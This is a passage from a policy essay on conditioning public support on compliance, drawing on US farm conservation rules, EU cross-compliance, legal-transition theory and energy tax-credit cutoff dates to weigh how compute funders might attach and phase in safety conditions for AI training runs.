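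The survey data stop in 2012, before insurance subsidies were tied to conservation again, so for the period after 2014 there are only estimates of farmers' incentives, not evidence of whether their behaviour changed. At 2010 prices, removing insurance subsidies from the scheme again would increase the erodible cropland on farms with weak incentives from 27 million to 45 million acres. The amount on farms with clearly sufficient incentives would fall from 25 million to less than 14 million acres. The effect is greater when crop prices are high, because most crop payments then shrink while insurance subsidies grow. High prices also encourage farmers to plough new land, so a benefit that rises with prices is especially useful.

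Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the agriculture committee, called the restored link "unneeded, costly, burdensome" at a 2017 hearing, Agri-Pulse reported. The head of an insurance company said some farmers had initially had problems with the new rules. A funder that wants as many people as possible in its programme always has a reason to drop its conditions, as Congress did in 1996.

### Inspections, waivers and lost benefits

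Two agencies in the Department of Agriculture enforce the conditions. The Natural Resources Conservation Service helps farmers write their plans and inspects a sample of land each year, while the Farm Service Agency decides whether to withhold benefits.

In 2001 inspectors reviewed 17,723 tracts of land. About three-quarters were a random sample, and state offices added the rest because they suspected a problem or wanted to follow up on an earlier exemption. The inspectors reported that 98 per cent of the tracts met the soil rules, but a third of the tracts didn't need a conservation plan, often because they were permanent pasture. Claassen and colleagues put the rate without those tracts at 92.8 per cent. Removing them should lower the rate only to about 97 per cent, so the 92.8 per cent figure also seems to count farmers as failing when inspectors had excused them for reasons such as bad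 weather or personal hardship.

Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed the Conservation Service's field offices in 2002, and 79 per cent of the officials replied. GAO's *Agricultural Conservation* (2003) reported that almost half of the offices were not implementing the provisions as they should. The auditors also criticised the choice of tracts and found that officials had overlooked significant deficiencies and waived penalties without adequate justification. Field staff both inspect farmers and give them free advice, which must make it awkward to report a violation, particularly if another agency may then waive the penalty.

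The department made some changes in response, but GAO later noted that officials in two states were still not randomly selecting which inspections to check for quality, mainly because of competing work and limited staff. In 2016, the department's inspector general found further weaknesses in the selection and review of tracts.

Few farmers have lost benefits for draining wetlands. Between 1986 and 1997, 1,136 farmers lost a total of $12.3 million, or about $11,000 each. They had drained 26,597 acres, roughly 8 per cent of the wetland that farmers converted in those years. The other 92 per cent must have been exempt, on farms that received no benefits, or converted in violation of the rules without a penalty, but the figures don't separate these cases. Officials can also impose a smaller penalty than the loss of all benefits, which is fairer for minor mistakes but reduces what a farmer can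 expect to lose.

The effect of weak enforcement is easy to see in a simple formula. A farmer who considers only money will comply in a given year if

p × L > G

p is the chance that the department finds a violation and imposes the penalty, L is the value of the benefits the farmer would lose, and G is the gain from breaking the rule. Each year from 1997 to 2006, the department inspected between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of the land subject to the conditions. If p is 1 per cent and L is $66,314, the expected loss is only about $660.

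In practice the deterrent is stronger than this. A drained wetland stays drained, so an inspector who misses it one year may find it later. A 1 per cent chance of detection each year adds up to almost 10 per cent over ten years, and a farmer who is caught loses benefits every year until the land is wet again. A 2017 study by Claassen and colleagues cites a survey in which farmers who thought violations were unlikely to be detected were less likely to comply.

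### The cutoff of 23 December 1985

The cutoff date was the day the Food Security Act became law. Farmers who started draining wetlands after that day could not qualify for an exemption, although those who followed the debate in Congress might have started earlier.

The Act let farmers go on using wetlands they had already drained, with no time limit. For highly erodible land already in crops, farmers had until 1990 to obtain a conservation plan and until 1995 to carry it out in full. Erodible land that came into production later had to meet the rules immediately.

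The rules differ for a practical reason. Farmers can start leaving stalks on an old field fairly cheaply, but restoring a drained wetland means giving up the crop and everything they spent on drainage. The best evidence that the condition worked also comes from the phase-in, because all the land in the 2017 comparison was already in crops before 1985. If Congress had permanently exempted existing cropland, it would have lost that benefit. About half of the wetlands that existed in the lower 48 states in 1780 were gone by the 1980s, and because the Act permanently exempted drained wetlands, it did nothing to bring them back.

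Even the phase-in left some lasting differences between older and newer plans. In 1996 the department tightened the standard for new plans on old cropland, requiring them to cut erosion by at least 75 per cent and to no more than twice T. Older plans remained valid, and a new owner could take them over with the land.

Congress also exempted wetland conversions that had "commenced" before the cutoff. According to the department's regulations, this was to avoid unnecessary economic hardship for people who had begun the work or committed money to it. Farmers qualified mainly by showing that drainage, filling or similar work had started on the wetland, or that they had spent or legally committed substantial funds through a contract or the purchase of materials. The contract or materials had to relate directly to that wetland, so a general intention to drain it was not enough. Farmers who met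 neither test could still ask for an exemption if they had taken on large financial obligations and would otherwise suffer undue hardship.

The exemption for unfinished work had two deadlines. Farmers had to ask for a ruling by 19 September 1988, while contracts and receipts were still fairly easy to find. They also had to finish the work by 1 January 1995, nine years after the cutoff. Without a finishing date, a farmer could have dug one ditch in 1985 and kept the right to drain the rest indefinitely.

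### A half-drained field

Suppose a farmer in Minnesota owns a 40-acre wetland. By 23 December 1985 she has drained 20 acres and grows corn on them. That November she signed a contract to have drainage pipes laid under another 12 acres. She hopes to drain the last 8 acres one day but has spent nothing on them.

She can farm the 20 drained acres for as long as she likes. She can replace the pipes when they wear out, but not with a system that drains more water. If she sells the farm, the buyer can carry on under the same terms.

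The 12 acres qualify because of the contract, provided she applies by September 1988. If she finishes on time, she can treat them like the first 20. If she runs out of money with 5 acres still wet, those 5 lose their exemption in January 1995.

The last 8 acres have no exemption. If she drains them in 1988, she loses her benefits in any year when she plants corn there, but keeps them if she grows only hay. If she waits until 1991, she loses the benefits as soon as she drains the land for crops, no matter what she plants, and doesn't get them back until she restores it. Either way, she risks the payments for her entire farm, including the 20 acres that are exempt.

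### European cross-compliance

The European Union made a similar scheme, called cross-compliance, compulsory in 2005. Some of its conditions were EU laws that farmers already had to obey, such as those on water pollution and animal welfare. A farmer who broke one of these laws could lose support as well as face the usual penalties. Other conditions were standards for soil and landscape that applied only to farmers who took the payments. National authorities generally had to inspect at least 1 per cent of recipients a year.

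The penalties were much lower than the American maximum. A farmer who broke a rule through negligence would typically lose 3 per cent of that year's payments, and one who did so deliberately 20 per cent. Officials may be more willing to impose a small penalty than to withdraw all of a farmer's payments, but a 3 per cent penalty with a 1 per cent chance of inspection is hardly a deterrent.

There is little evidence on what the European scheme achieved. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2016 that the Commission lacked the information to assess the scheme's effectiveness properly. The EU replaced it in 2023 with a broader set of conditions and weakened them in 2024 after large protests by farmers. It exempted farms of up to 10 hectares from inspections and penalties. These farms made up about 65 per cent of recipients but only about 10 per cent of the farmland, so the exemption was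 a sensible way to reduce paperwork without giving up much of the benefit.

### From farmland to compute

Conservation compliance had a wide reach because most large farms already took federal money. In the 2004 study, farms that received payments accounted for 86 per cent of American cropland. No public compute programme covers a comparable share of frontier AI training.

Farm payments also recur every year, so a farmer who drains a wetland now risks losing next year's payments and all later ones. A developer may need public compute for only a few months, and it keeps the finished model. The funder then has nothing to withhold unless the developer wants another allocation. Regular allocations, or tax relief each time a company replaces its chips, would be closer to the annual payments that give farmers a reason to comply.

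Land is easier to inspect than a model because it stays in one place, and an official can compare aerial photographs from before and after a suspected violation. A developer, by contrast, can quickly copy a model's weights to another country. A funder that owns the computers can record how much processing a project used, but these records don't show whether the developer tested the model properly or protected it after moving it elsewhere.

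The number of recipients also affects enforcement. With hundreds of thousands of farms, the department can inspect a sample and accept that it will miss some violations, since each usually affects only a small area. There are so few frontier developers that a funder could inspect them all every year, and it would need to, because a single violation could do far more harm than a drained wetland. Officials also could not treat waivers as routine. The small number of developers makes the condition harder to evaluate, too. Researchers could estimate the effect on erosion because they had thousands of similar points of land to compare, which a handful of AI companies would not provide.

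The department's experience with T is easier to apply to AI. Scientists already doubted the basis for T in the 1970s, and enforcing it strictly would have driven land out of production, so the department approved practices it knew would reduce erosion at a reasonable cost. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are also imperfect, so a funder might do better to start with specific practices, such as access controls and outside testing, than to require a safety score that nobody can measure reliably.

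The limit on replacing old drainage may also be useful, because it lets a farmer maintain exempt drainage but not enlarge it under the exemption. A funder could similarly let a developer fix faults in an exempt model but apply the safety condition if further training made the model substantially more capable. This limit would be harder to enforce, because developers often don't know what additional training will do until they test the result, whereas an engineer can calculate how much water a pipe will carry.

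## Arguments for and against exempting existing projects

Lawyers and economists have long argued over whether people who acted under old rules should get relief from new ones, such as the farm law's permanent exemption for drained wetlands or its phase-in for existing cropland. Most of their work concerns taxes, land and pollution, but much of their reasoning also applies to a developer that is partway through training a model when a funder changes its terms.

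### Reliance, refitting and political support

Lawyers have traditionally distrusted retroactive rules because people act to gain some advantage under existing law, and a retroactive rule changes the legal result after they have acted (Frisch 2007). A developer that chose its data and booked its chips under a funder's published terms could make the same complaint if those terms changed during its training run.

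Changing an existing project also tends to cost more than building it correctly in the first place. Congress heard both arguments in 1977, when it imposed new pollution controls through the New Source Review programme but exempted existing facilities. According to Hsu (2006), supporters of the exemption said that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that it was much more efficient to install the controls during construction. For an AI model, the difference in cost can be extreme if, for example, a developer can meet a condition on training data only by training the model again from the start.

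Exemptions also make rules easier to pass. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told a 2016 event that they can "buy the support of existing sources", or at least reduce their opposition (Harvey 2016). Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* explains that legislators can protect their constituents by placing most of the burden on factories not yet built. Existing firms may welcome strict rules for new factories, because these make it harder for competitors to enter the market. In a compute programme meant to help newcomers, that effect would work against the programme's purpose.

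### The case against relief

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government action is much like any other uncertainty. The government doesn't usually compensate a company when a new technology makes its factory obsolete. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, summarise the argument: the government should treat changes in the law the same way, because people who expect relief have less reason to prepare for rules they can anticipate.

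Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares relief from new rules with government aid after floods. If the government covers half of every flood loss, people build too much beside rivers because they keep all the gains from building there but bear only half of the flood losses. A manufacturer that expects an exemption from future safety rules will similarly invest too much in a product that may prove dangerous. If it expected no exemption, it would invest less in products that were more likely to be harmful.

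On this view, the argument from reliance is circular. People can reasonably expect an exemption only if governments normally grant one, so their expectations can't be used to decide whether governments should. In some cases, Kaplow also supports making a rule retroactive. If a product was always dangerous and the regulator has only just found out, the maker should also be held responsible for the earlier harm. Otherwise manufacturers could ignore a danger until a regulator noticed it. But if the harm arises only because circumstances have changed, such as when an old product starts to interfere with a new technology, the rule should cover only harm from then on.

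This reasoning assumes the new rule is good, because exempting projects from a bad rule limits the damage it does. Kaplow warned in 2003 that readers had sometimes taken his earlier article too far, partly because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". His 2003 article recommends a method of analysis and allows for different answers in different fields.

He is also sceptical about using relief to win political support. Relief could weaken opposition to a bad rule as easily as to a good one, and it may go only to the most influential of those who lose from the rule. If companies expect to keep a benefit after the government ends it for everyone else, they have more reason to lobby for it at the start. AI developers would have more to gain from lobbying for publicly funded compute without conditions if they could count on an exemption from any later safety conditions.

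Other critics focus on how owners respond to an exemption. Huber (2019) explains that owners may keep old equipment running longer if new rules apply only to its replacement. In extreme cases, pollution can end up higher than if the government had changed nothing. The exemption for coal-fired power plants under the Clean Air Act is the most notorious example. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that exemptions without significant limits create undesirable incentives and can't be justified as fair.

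### Shavell's condition for an exemption

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Steven Shavell (2008) explains when an exemption is worthwhile, using the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to meet the rules of the time. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available. A new factory should install it, but the old factory would have to pay for a second scrubber, and society would gain only the improvement over the first.

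In slightly simplified notation, society does better to leave the old precaution in place if

p₁ × h + m ≤ x + p₂ × h + t − s

Here h is the size of the possible harm, p₁ is the chance of it with the old precaution, and p₂ is the chance with the new one. The new precaution costs x. Keeping the old one costs m in maintenance, while switching costs an extra t in disruption and recovers s if the owner can sell the old equipment. The left side is the total cost of staying put and the right side is the total cost of switching. Rearranging gives a form that is easier to use:

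(p₁ − p₂) × h ≤ x + t − m − s

The owner should therefore get an exemption when the reduction in expected harm is no greater than the net cost of switching.

In one of Shavell's examples, the possible harm is $700,000 and the old device leaves a 7 per cent chance of it. A new device costs $20,000 and lowers the chance to 5 per cent. Switching would prevent $14,000 of expected harm, which is less than the new device costs, so an exemption is better. If the old device cost $9,000 to maintain, switching would cost a net $11,000 and the owner should switch.

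The condition applies only to durable precautions, such as equipment, building design or staff training. An exemption makes no sense for effort that people can change at any time, such as how often they inspect a tank for leaks, because past inspections don't make future ones more expensive.

Exemptions are also unnecessary under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm it causes and so has a reason to switch exactly when switching is worthwhile. This wouldn't fully work for AI, because a serious disaster could cause more harm than the developer could pay for.

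Shavell thinks Kaplow's criticism applies mainly to taxes and strict liability. Kaplow's side tends to assume that a change is good for everyone, but a standard that suits a new factory may be wasteful for an old one. Shavell also argues that under a regulatory standard, expecting an exemption can't make companies careless about the precautions the regulator controls, because they still have to meet the existing standard.

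This second reply is less convincing for AI. Many developers have had no earlier safety standard to meet, so they have chosen their own precautions and could have chosen better ones. Shavell accepts that without an earlier precaution there is no previous investment in safety to preserve. In that case, only the extra cost of adapting a project already under way (t in the formula) can justify an exemption.

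The size of t depends on the condition. The table below applies the formula to two possible safety conditions on one training run, using invented figures in millions of dollars. The developer has no earlier precaution in place, so m and s are zero.

| | Guarding the weights | Removing dangerous training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure in any run (x) | 2 | 1 |
| Extra cost for a run under way (t) | 1 | 60 |
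| Size of the possible harm (h) | 500 | 2,000 |
| Reduction in the chance of harm | 3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected benefit | 15 | 20 |
| New run | Comply | Comply |
| Run under way | Comply | Exempt |

The developer should guard the existing model's weights but needn't restart the training run to remove the data. Restarting would also be worthwhile if the possible harm were above $6.1 billion. Estimates of harm from advanced AI vary by far more than that, so the formula is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for reaching an answer.

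### Four kinds of transition relief

A government can choose between several kinds of relief, and arguments for one kind often don't support the others.

| Relief | Treatment of the existing project | Best argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Never has to comply | Complying will always cost more than it is worth |
| Phase-in | Complies by a set date | The owner needs time, or complying will get cheaper |
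| Exemption until modification | Complies when the owner makes a major change | Complying is cheaper during other work |
| Compensation | Complies now, and the government pays for some or all of the loss | The harm is serious, but the owner can't easily bear the cost |

A permanent exemption makes sense for a house that stands 30 feet from a road when a new rule requires 50, because moving it will always be expensive and the benefit is mostly a nicer view. The case for exempting old power plants, however, weakens every year, because they cost more to maintain as they age and pollution controls improve. Shavell would therefore put a time limit on their exemption or make the owners show that it is still justified. *Billboards and Big Utilities* describes a 1998 Senate bill that would have given existing generating units ten years to comply.

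An exemption that lasts until modification requires owners to comply when they renovate, because compliance can cost less then. In another of Shavell's examples, a $22,000 device would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, but installing it would cause $8,000 of disruption. The total cost of $30,000 exceeds the benefit, so an exemption is better unless the owner is already renovating. If the renovation reduces the disruption to $1,000, the total cost falls to $23,000 and the owner should install the device.

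Owners may avoid useful changes to keep the exemption. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that power plants cut capital spending for this reason. An AI developer might similarly leave a security flaw in an exempt model unless it could make repairs without losing the exemption, as a farmer can when maintaining old drainage.

Compensation costs the government money, but it is the only kind of relief in the table under which the existing project must comply at once. For the same amount of relief, Kaplow ranks compensation above an exemption when a product is dangerous, because production can stop immediately. He ranks an exemption above a general delay, which also lets new projects escape the rule for a time. All three can encourage too much risky investment if people expect them.

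Kaplow also argues that applying a slightly weaker rule immediately is often better than delaying the full one. The last increases in strictness usually add the least net benefit, so a rule at 90 per cent strength may lose much less than 10 per cent of the gain, while a delay loses all of the gain for as long as it lasts.

A compute funder can compensate a developer for delays by providing more machine time. If a developer had to pause 4,096 chips for two weeks to meet a new condition, it would lose about 1.4 million chip-hours, worth about €2.8 million at €2 per chip-hour. The funder could extend the allocation by two weeks, which would be much cheaper than paying for a restart.

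The way a subsidy is paid also affects whether existing projects are exempt from later changes. Kaplow compares a subsidy of $100 a year for ten years with a single payment of $800 at the start, which could be worth the same. If the government later ends the programme, someone who received the single payment keeps all of it, which has the same effect as an exemption. Similarly, a funder that provides a year's compute at once gives up its influence, while one that releases it monthly can apply new terms to the remaining months, as far as the law and the contract allow.

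Insurance against changes in the law would make relief less necessary, but hardly anyone can buy it. Masur and Nash say this is because it is hard to price. Shavell, in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014), says it is because a new law causes losses for many people at once. He concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat less strict than they would be if people could insure. Large companies with many shareholders don't need much protection because each shareholder bears only a little of the loss. A start-up whose main asset is one half-trained model has a much better case for compensation or extra time.

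Companies will press for whichever relief suits them. Masur and Nash therefore suggest that the legislature should often decide whether to allow any relief, while an independent agency decides what form it takes and who gets it.

### Choosing the cutoff date

The cutoff for an exemption could be the day the government announces a rule, enacts it or puts it into effect. Local zoning laws use different dates. Shavell cites a Massachusetts statute that protects buildings lawfully begun before the first public notice of a hearing on the new rule, while Bloomington, Indiana, protects structures and uses that existed when its rule took effect. Congress used the date of enactment for its wetland rule.

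A later cutoff gives people more time to start projects that qualify. Suppose a government announces a safety condition for large training runs, enacts it after five months and brings it into force after nine. Developers begin four such runs a month. An exemption would save each run $2 million, but starting early costs $500,000 for every month that a developer brings a run forward, because its data and software are less ready. The number of runs brought forward, N, is then

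N = r × S / c

where r is the number of runs normally begun each month, S is the saving from an exemption and c is the monthly cost of starting early. Developers will start up to four months early, so N is 4 × 2 / 0.5, or 16 runs. This assumes that they know the cutoff in advance and can find enough chips.

| Cutoff date | Exempt runs already planned for the period after the announcement | Runs brought forward | Total |
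|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enactment, month 5 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Entry into force, month 9 | 36 | 16 | 52 |

Runs that began before the announcement are exempt in all three cases. With a cutoff at entry into force, the condition would hardly apply to anyone for the first four months, because developers would already have started the runs planned for that time. A chip shortage would reduce the rush. If developers could find machines for only half of the 16 runs, the total would be 44.

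A cutoff at announcement prevents the rush, as long as nobody learns of the plan early. But developers then have to plan around a rule that may change or never pass, and some may postpone useful work unnecessarily. The government could reduce this problem by publishing a detailed draft and letting the early cutoff lapse if it doesn't enact the rule within, say, a year. A cutoff at enactment gives developers a final text to work from, but they can often anticipate the date and may rush to start projects before it.

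The test for whether a run has started affects the rush to beat the cutoff as much as the date does. If a developer could qualify by reserving chips or training for a single day, starting early might cost only $100,000 a month. At that cost, the formula gives 80 runs, or 20 months' worth. The test should therefore require a substantial part of the real work, and there should be a deadline for finishing the run, like the one for half-drained wetlands.

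Shorter exemptions also weaken the incentive to start runs early. If a phase-in reduced the saving from $2 million to $500,000, developers would bring forward only four runs. In his basic model, Shavell treats the number of projects as fixed. When he allows people to start projects early to qualify for an exemption, he concludes that exemptions are desirable less often.

A compute funder can prevent a rush to qualify for the exemption more easily than a legislature can, because its recipients can't start using public compute until they receive an allocation. If the funder exempts only awards made before the announcement, later applicants can't qualify by hurrying. They could still start early on private chips, but they would have to forgo public support for that run.

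### Applying the arguments to AI models

AI companies often replace their models within months. Changing how a model was made brings little benefit if its developer will soon retire it, which favours exempting it until then. Owners of old power plants can profit from running them for decades, but few customers want an outdated model when a much better one costs about the same.

People can keep using downloaded weights for years after the developer stops offering the product, and a developer can build several new models on one exempt base. An exemption for "the model" could therefore keep covering new work, much like an exemption for an old power plant that its owner keeps rebuilding. This favours a short exemption that covers one named version and ends on a fixed date. For open models, even a short exemption from pre-release testing could be too long, because people could keep using the untested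 weights after it ends.

Under Shavell's distinction between equipment and effort, the case for exempting existing projects depends on the condition. Incident reporting, misuse monitoring and testing are continuing efforts, so conditions on them could apply to existing models almost at once, perhaps after a few weeks to set up procedures. Training data is more like equipment because changing it would mean restarting training, which is a reason to exempt the current run from conditions on data unless the danger is large enough to justify a restart.

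The possibility of harm to outsiders favours a short phase-in. A developer weighing the cost of compliance will mostly consider its own potential losses, but h in Shavell's formula includes harm to everyone. Governments often refuse exemptions from building and health rules for similar reasons. Shavell's examples include safety fencing, dangerous signs and connections to sewers, where compliance is fairly cheap and the benefits can be large. The same is probably true of protecting model weights.

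It is harder to judge whether developers could have foreseen the condition. Governments have discussed safety tests for the largest models since at least 2023, so a developer that begins a large run now has little reason to be surprised by a testing requirement, which favours a short phase-in. But an American developer that planned around President Trump's July 2025 order, which dropped the safety terms for data centres on federal land, had less reason to expect them back soon. Developers may also expect testing but be unable to predict which data a funder will ban. A longer exemption is easier to defend for such a specific condition, especially for a small developer that can't spread the risk.

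Masur and Nash cite Nash and Revesz's support for a narrower exemption for companies that invest in advanced pollution controls before the law requires them. A compute funder could similarly give extra time only to developers that had already secured their model weights and tested earlier models. Developers that expected a safety condition would then have a reason to improve their practices early, whereas an exemption based only on the start date would give them a reason to rush to start training before the cutoff.

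## Cutoff dates in pollution control, energy tax credits and research funding

American regulators, tax officials and research funders have set many cutoff dates. Records from four of them help show whether people rush to start projects before a cutoff or keep old ones going long after it. The four cutoffs also used quite different definitions of "started".

### Which power plants count as new

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for new industrial facilities, based on the best proven pollution controls. Existing facilities generally didn't have to meet them. Under EPA's *40 CFR 60.1* (2016), a facility is new if its construction commenced after EPA published the standard, or the proposed standard if that came first. For large power-plant boilers the cutoff was 17 August 1971, when EPA published its proposal, four months before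 the final rule, so a utility couldn't avoid the standard by starting construction after seeing the proposal.

The original regulations defined "commenced" as having a contractual obligation to carry out a continuous programme of construction within a reasonable time. The Potomac Electric Power Company's (PEPCO's) purchase of a boiler for a new generating unit at Chalk Point, Maryland, showed how firm that obligation had to be. In July 1971 PEPCO told a boiler maker that it intended to order the boiler, "subject to a mutually satisfactory contract". By the cutoff the maker had begun designing the boiler but hadn't bought materials or hired subcontractors. They signed a formal contract in April 1973, when the boiler was 75 per cent built.

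EPA decided that the unit was new, and a federal appeals court agreed in *Potomac Electric Power Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981). EPA asked whether PEPCO would have incurred "significant liability" by cancelling the boiler before the cutoff, either through a cancellation fee or because the supplier had already spent money on the order. The judges found PEPCO's argument that it had a binding contract persuasive under contract law, but they accepted EPA's stricter test. Congress wanted the best controls on new plants without forcing owners into expensive refits, so it made sense to include every owner who could still change plans cheaply. The test also meant that EPA did not have to interpret large numbers of business letters.

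EPA had reasoned the same way in earlier cases. It rejected a letter of intent from the United Illuminating Company, then changed its mind when the utility produced an order that its boiler maker had placed with a parts supplier. Tampa Electric qualified because its boiler maker's orders had apparently exposed it to a liability of $950,000. Hawaiian Electric had plans for two boilers but could cancel one without cost until July 1972, so EPA exempted only the other.

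PEPCO also had agreements for turbines and engineering work, but these didn't help because the standard applied to the boiler. Relying on paperwork has another weakness, which is that a regulator who looked only at the date on a contract would be easy to fool. The parties to the engineering contract signed it in November 1974 but gave it an "effective date" of April 1971, though the court didn't suggest that they had done this to win an exemption.

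PEPCO built at its own risk after the cutoff, and made the problem worse by waiting until 1977 to ask for a ruling. EPA took almost three more years to decide, and the court ruled in June 1981, a few months before the unit was due to open. The 1985 farm law avoided such delays by giving farmers less than three years to claim an exemption for unfinished drainage.

Some air-pollution permits use a stricter definition of when construction starts. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Section 204.320 Commence* requires the owner of a major new source to have all its preconstruction permits and to have either begun continuous work on the site or signed agreements that it can't cancel without substantial loss.

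### When an old plant becomes a new one

An existing plant loses its exemption if the owner makes a physical or operating change that increases its emissions. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement don't count. EPA can also treat a facility as new if the replacement parts cost more than half as much as a comparable new facility.

Owners and regulators have argued for decades about what is routine. In the 1980s, Wisconsin Electric planned to replace major parts of boilers that dated from 1935 to 1950 to keep the boilers running for many more years. EPA decided that this was not routine, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1990.

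They have also argued about how to measure an increase in emissions. Suppose a boiler emits one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour but breaks down so often that it runs for only 5,000 hours a year. The owner replaces the worn parts, and it now runs for 7,000 hours. The new-source standards don't apply because its hourly emissions haven't changed, but its yearly emissions have risen by 2,000 tons, which can trigger permit requirements under the 1977 New Source Review programme. In 2007, the Supreme Court allowed EPA to use a different measure for each programme.

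In 2003 EPA tried to simplify matters by treating many replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20 per cent of the cost of replacing the whole unit. Under this rule, an owner could have rebuilt most of a plant in instalments without losing the exemption. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2006.

### Whether owners kept old plants running

The American power industry kept many of its old plants. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that units dating from before 1978 produced 45 per cent of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010, but 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. These figures alone are poor evidence that the exemption kept the plants open, because an owner that has already paid for a plant and can buy cheap coal has a good reason to keep running it under almost any rules.

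In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), Robert Stavins reviewed the theory and evidence and concluded that stricter rules for new plants slow their construction, raise the cost of reducing pollution and can even increase pollution for a time. An earlier study by Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) covered 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that the rules had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years, but they didn't find a significant resulting increase in emissions.

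Garth Heutel's *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (2011) models how a strict standard for new boilers leads owners to put off replacing old ones. Heutel's analysis of American power-plant data supports this explanation, although a simulation of what owners would have done without the exemption for old boilers depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found evidence that power plants cut capital spending to keep their exemptions when the government began to enforce New Source Review more strictly in the late 1990s. Investment seems to have fallen more at plants without modern pollution controls, which risked losing an exemption, than at plants that already had the controls, which faced much less risk. But they found no clear effect on emissions or the plants' other inputs. Similarly, John List and colleagues (2004) found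 that New Source Review discouraged modifications at existing factories in New York State but didn't hasten the closure of dirty ones.

There is fairly good evidence that the exemption delayed investment and replacement, but much weaker evidence that it increased pollution. An exemption does less damage when another rule covers the same harm, which may be part of the reason. A national cap on power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions began in 1995 and gave owners of exempt plants a separate incentive to pollute less.

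### The July 2026 deadline for wind and solar power

Wind and solar developers had to meet a cutoff to keep their tax credits, which gives them much the same reason to hurry as a developer trying to avoid a burden. A tax law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 limits the main federal credits to projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. The credits are worth at least 30 per cent of a project's cost, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush as prices*.

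Congress used to tie such credits to finished projects, so developers sometimes rushed to meet the deadline. American developers installed about 13 gigawatts of wind power in 2012, when the wind credit was due to expire at the end of the year, but only about 1 gigawatt in 2013. Some developers also abandoned projects that might miss the deadline. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Oregon Environmental Council v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026) describes how Congress responded by tying the credits to the start of construction instead.

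From 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepted two ways to prove that construction had started. A developer could begin "physical work of a significant nature" or spend at least 5 per cent of the project's total cost. Either way, it then had to make continuous progress.

Three days after signing the 2025 law, President Trump ordered the Treasury to stop developers from manipulating the deadline. The resulting IRS notice, *Beginning of Construction Requirements for Purposes of the Termination of Clean Electricity* (2025), removed the 5 per cent option for wind projects and for solar projects above 1.5 megawatts. It came out in mid-August and applied to projects that had not begun by 2 September, so developers had a little over two weeks to use the old test.

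The notice lists many activities that don't count as physical work, including design, financing, permits, surveys and clearing the site. Digging the foundation for a wind turbine counts, as does fixing racks for solar panels to the ground. Factory work on parts such as transformers can also count, if the developer signed a binding contract before the work began and the supplier doesn't normally keep the parts in stock. A contract isn't binding for this purpose if it caps damages for breach at less than 5 per cent of the price.

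A developer also can't use an unrelated company's early start to qualify for the exemption. If that company orders custom equipment in 2025 and sells it to the developer in 2026, the developer can use the equipment, but the 2025 work doesn't count towards its project. Without this rule, speculators could order parts before the deadline and sell the exemption along with them.

The test in the IRS notice sets no minimum amount of work, so a small job is enough if it is the right kind, even though the IRS said it wanted developers to have built "a substantial portion" of a project by the deadline. The IRS also treats the turbines of a single wind farm as one facility, so digging one foundation can count as starting construction on the whole farm. The developer then has until the end of the fourth calendar year after the year construction began to finish the project. A project that began in June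 2026 has until the end of 2030, or later if the developer can show that it kept building continuously.

### Projects caught by the change in the test

Hopi Utilities Corporation, which belongs to the Hopi tribe, had planned to qualify a solar project by spending 5 per cent of its cost. It had spent that much by December 2025, but the notice had already removed that option. It told the court that it was paying for faster reviews and extra legal work to start physical construction in time, and that it no longer expected a second project to qualify. A consultant said that his client had put two solar and battery projects into "hibernation". San Francisco's public utility reported that some developers had withdrawn their bids and that others wanted the city to bear the cost if they lost the credit. These accounts come from people on the challengers' side, but they are specific and plausible.

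Senator Charles Grassley said Congress had meant to give developers a year to go ahead under the existing guidance. He held up three Treasury nominees while he waited to see whether the department would respect that intent.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly (2026) vacated the notice on 6 June 2026, four weeks before the deadline. According to National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates IRS Notice 2025-42* (2026), she found that the IRS had not properly explained why it was removing the 5 per cent test or why it had singled out wind and solar power. She also found that it had ignored milder alternatives that industry groups had proposed and more than a decade of reliance on the old guidance.

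The ruling came too late to help many developers. An appeal could have revived the notice after the deadline, leaving developers that had relied only on the 5 per cent test with no way to correct the mistake. Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates IRS Notice 2025-42, Restoring Five Percent Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the judge saw "almost zero chance" that the parties' rights to appeal would run out before 4 July. Lawyers interviewed for Acharya's *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (2026) expected little change in behaviour. Some people in the industry were also unsure what the ruling had done. A technical adviser told PV Tech for *US solar rush intensifies as ‘safe harbour’ deadline triggers procurement shift* (2026) that she thought the restored test covered only projects under 1.5 megawatts, which had been the rule under the notice.

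### How many projects rushed to qualify

Before the deadline, the research firm Wood Mackenzie made a preliminary estimate that developers had effectively secured credits for more than 200 gigawatts of solar power, nearly enough to double the country's existing capacity. Ian Nieboer's *Paper Anniversary* (2026), a note for the energy research company Enverus, gives a lower count of 133.8 gigawatts under construction. The two firms probably define a qualifying project differently.

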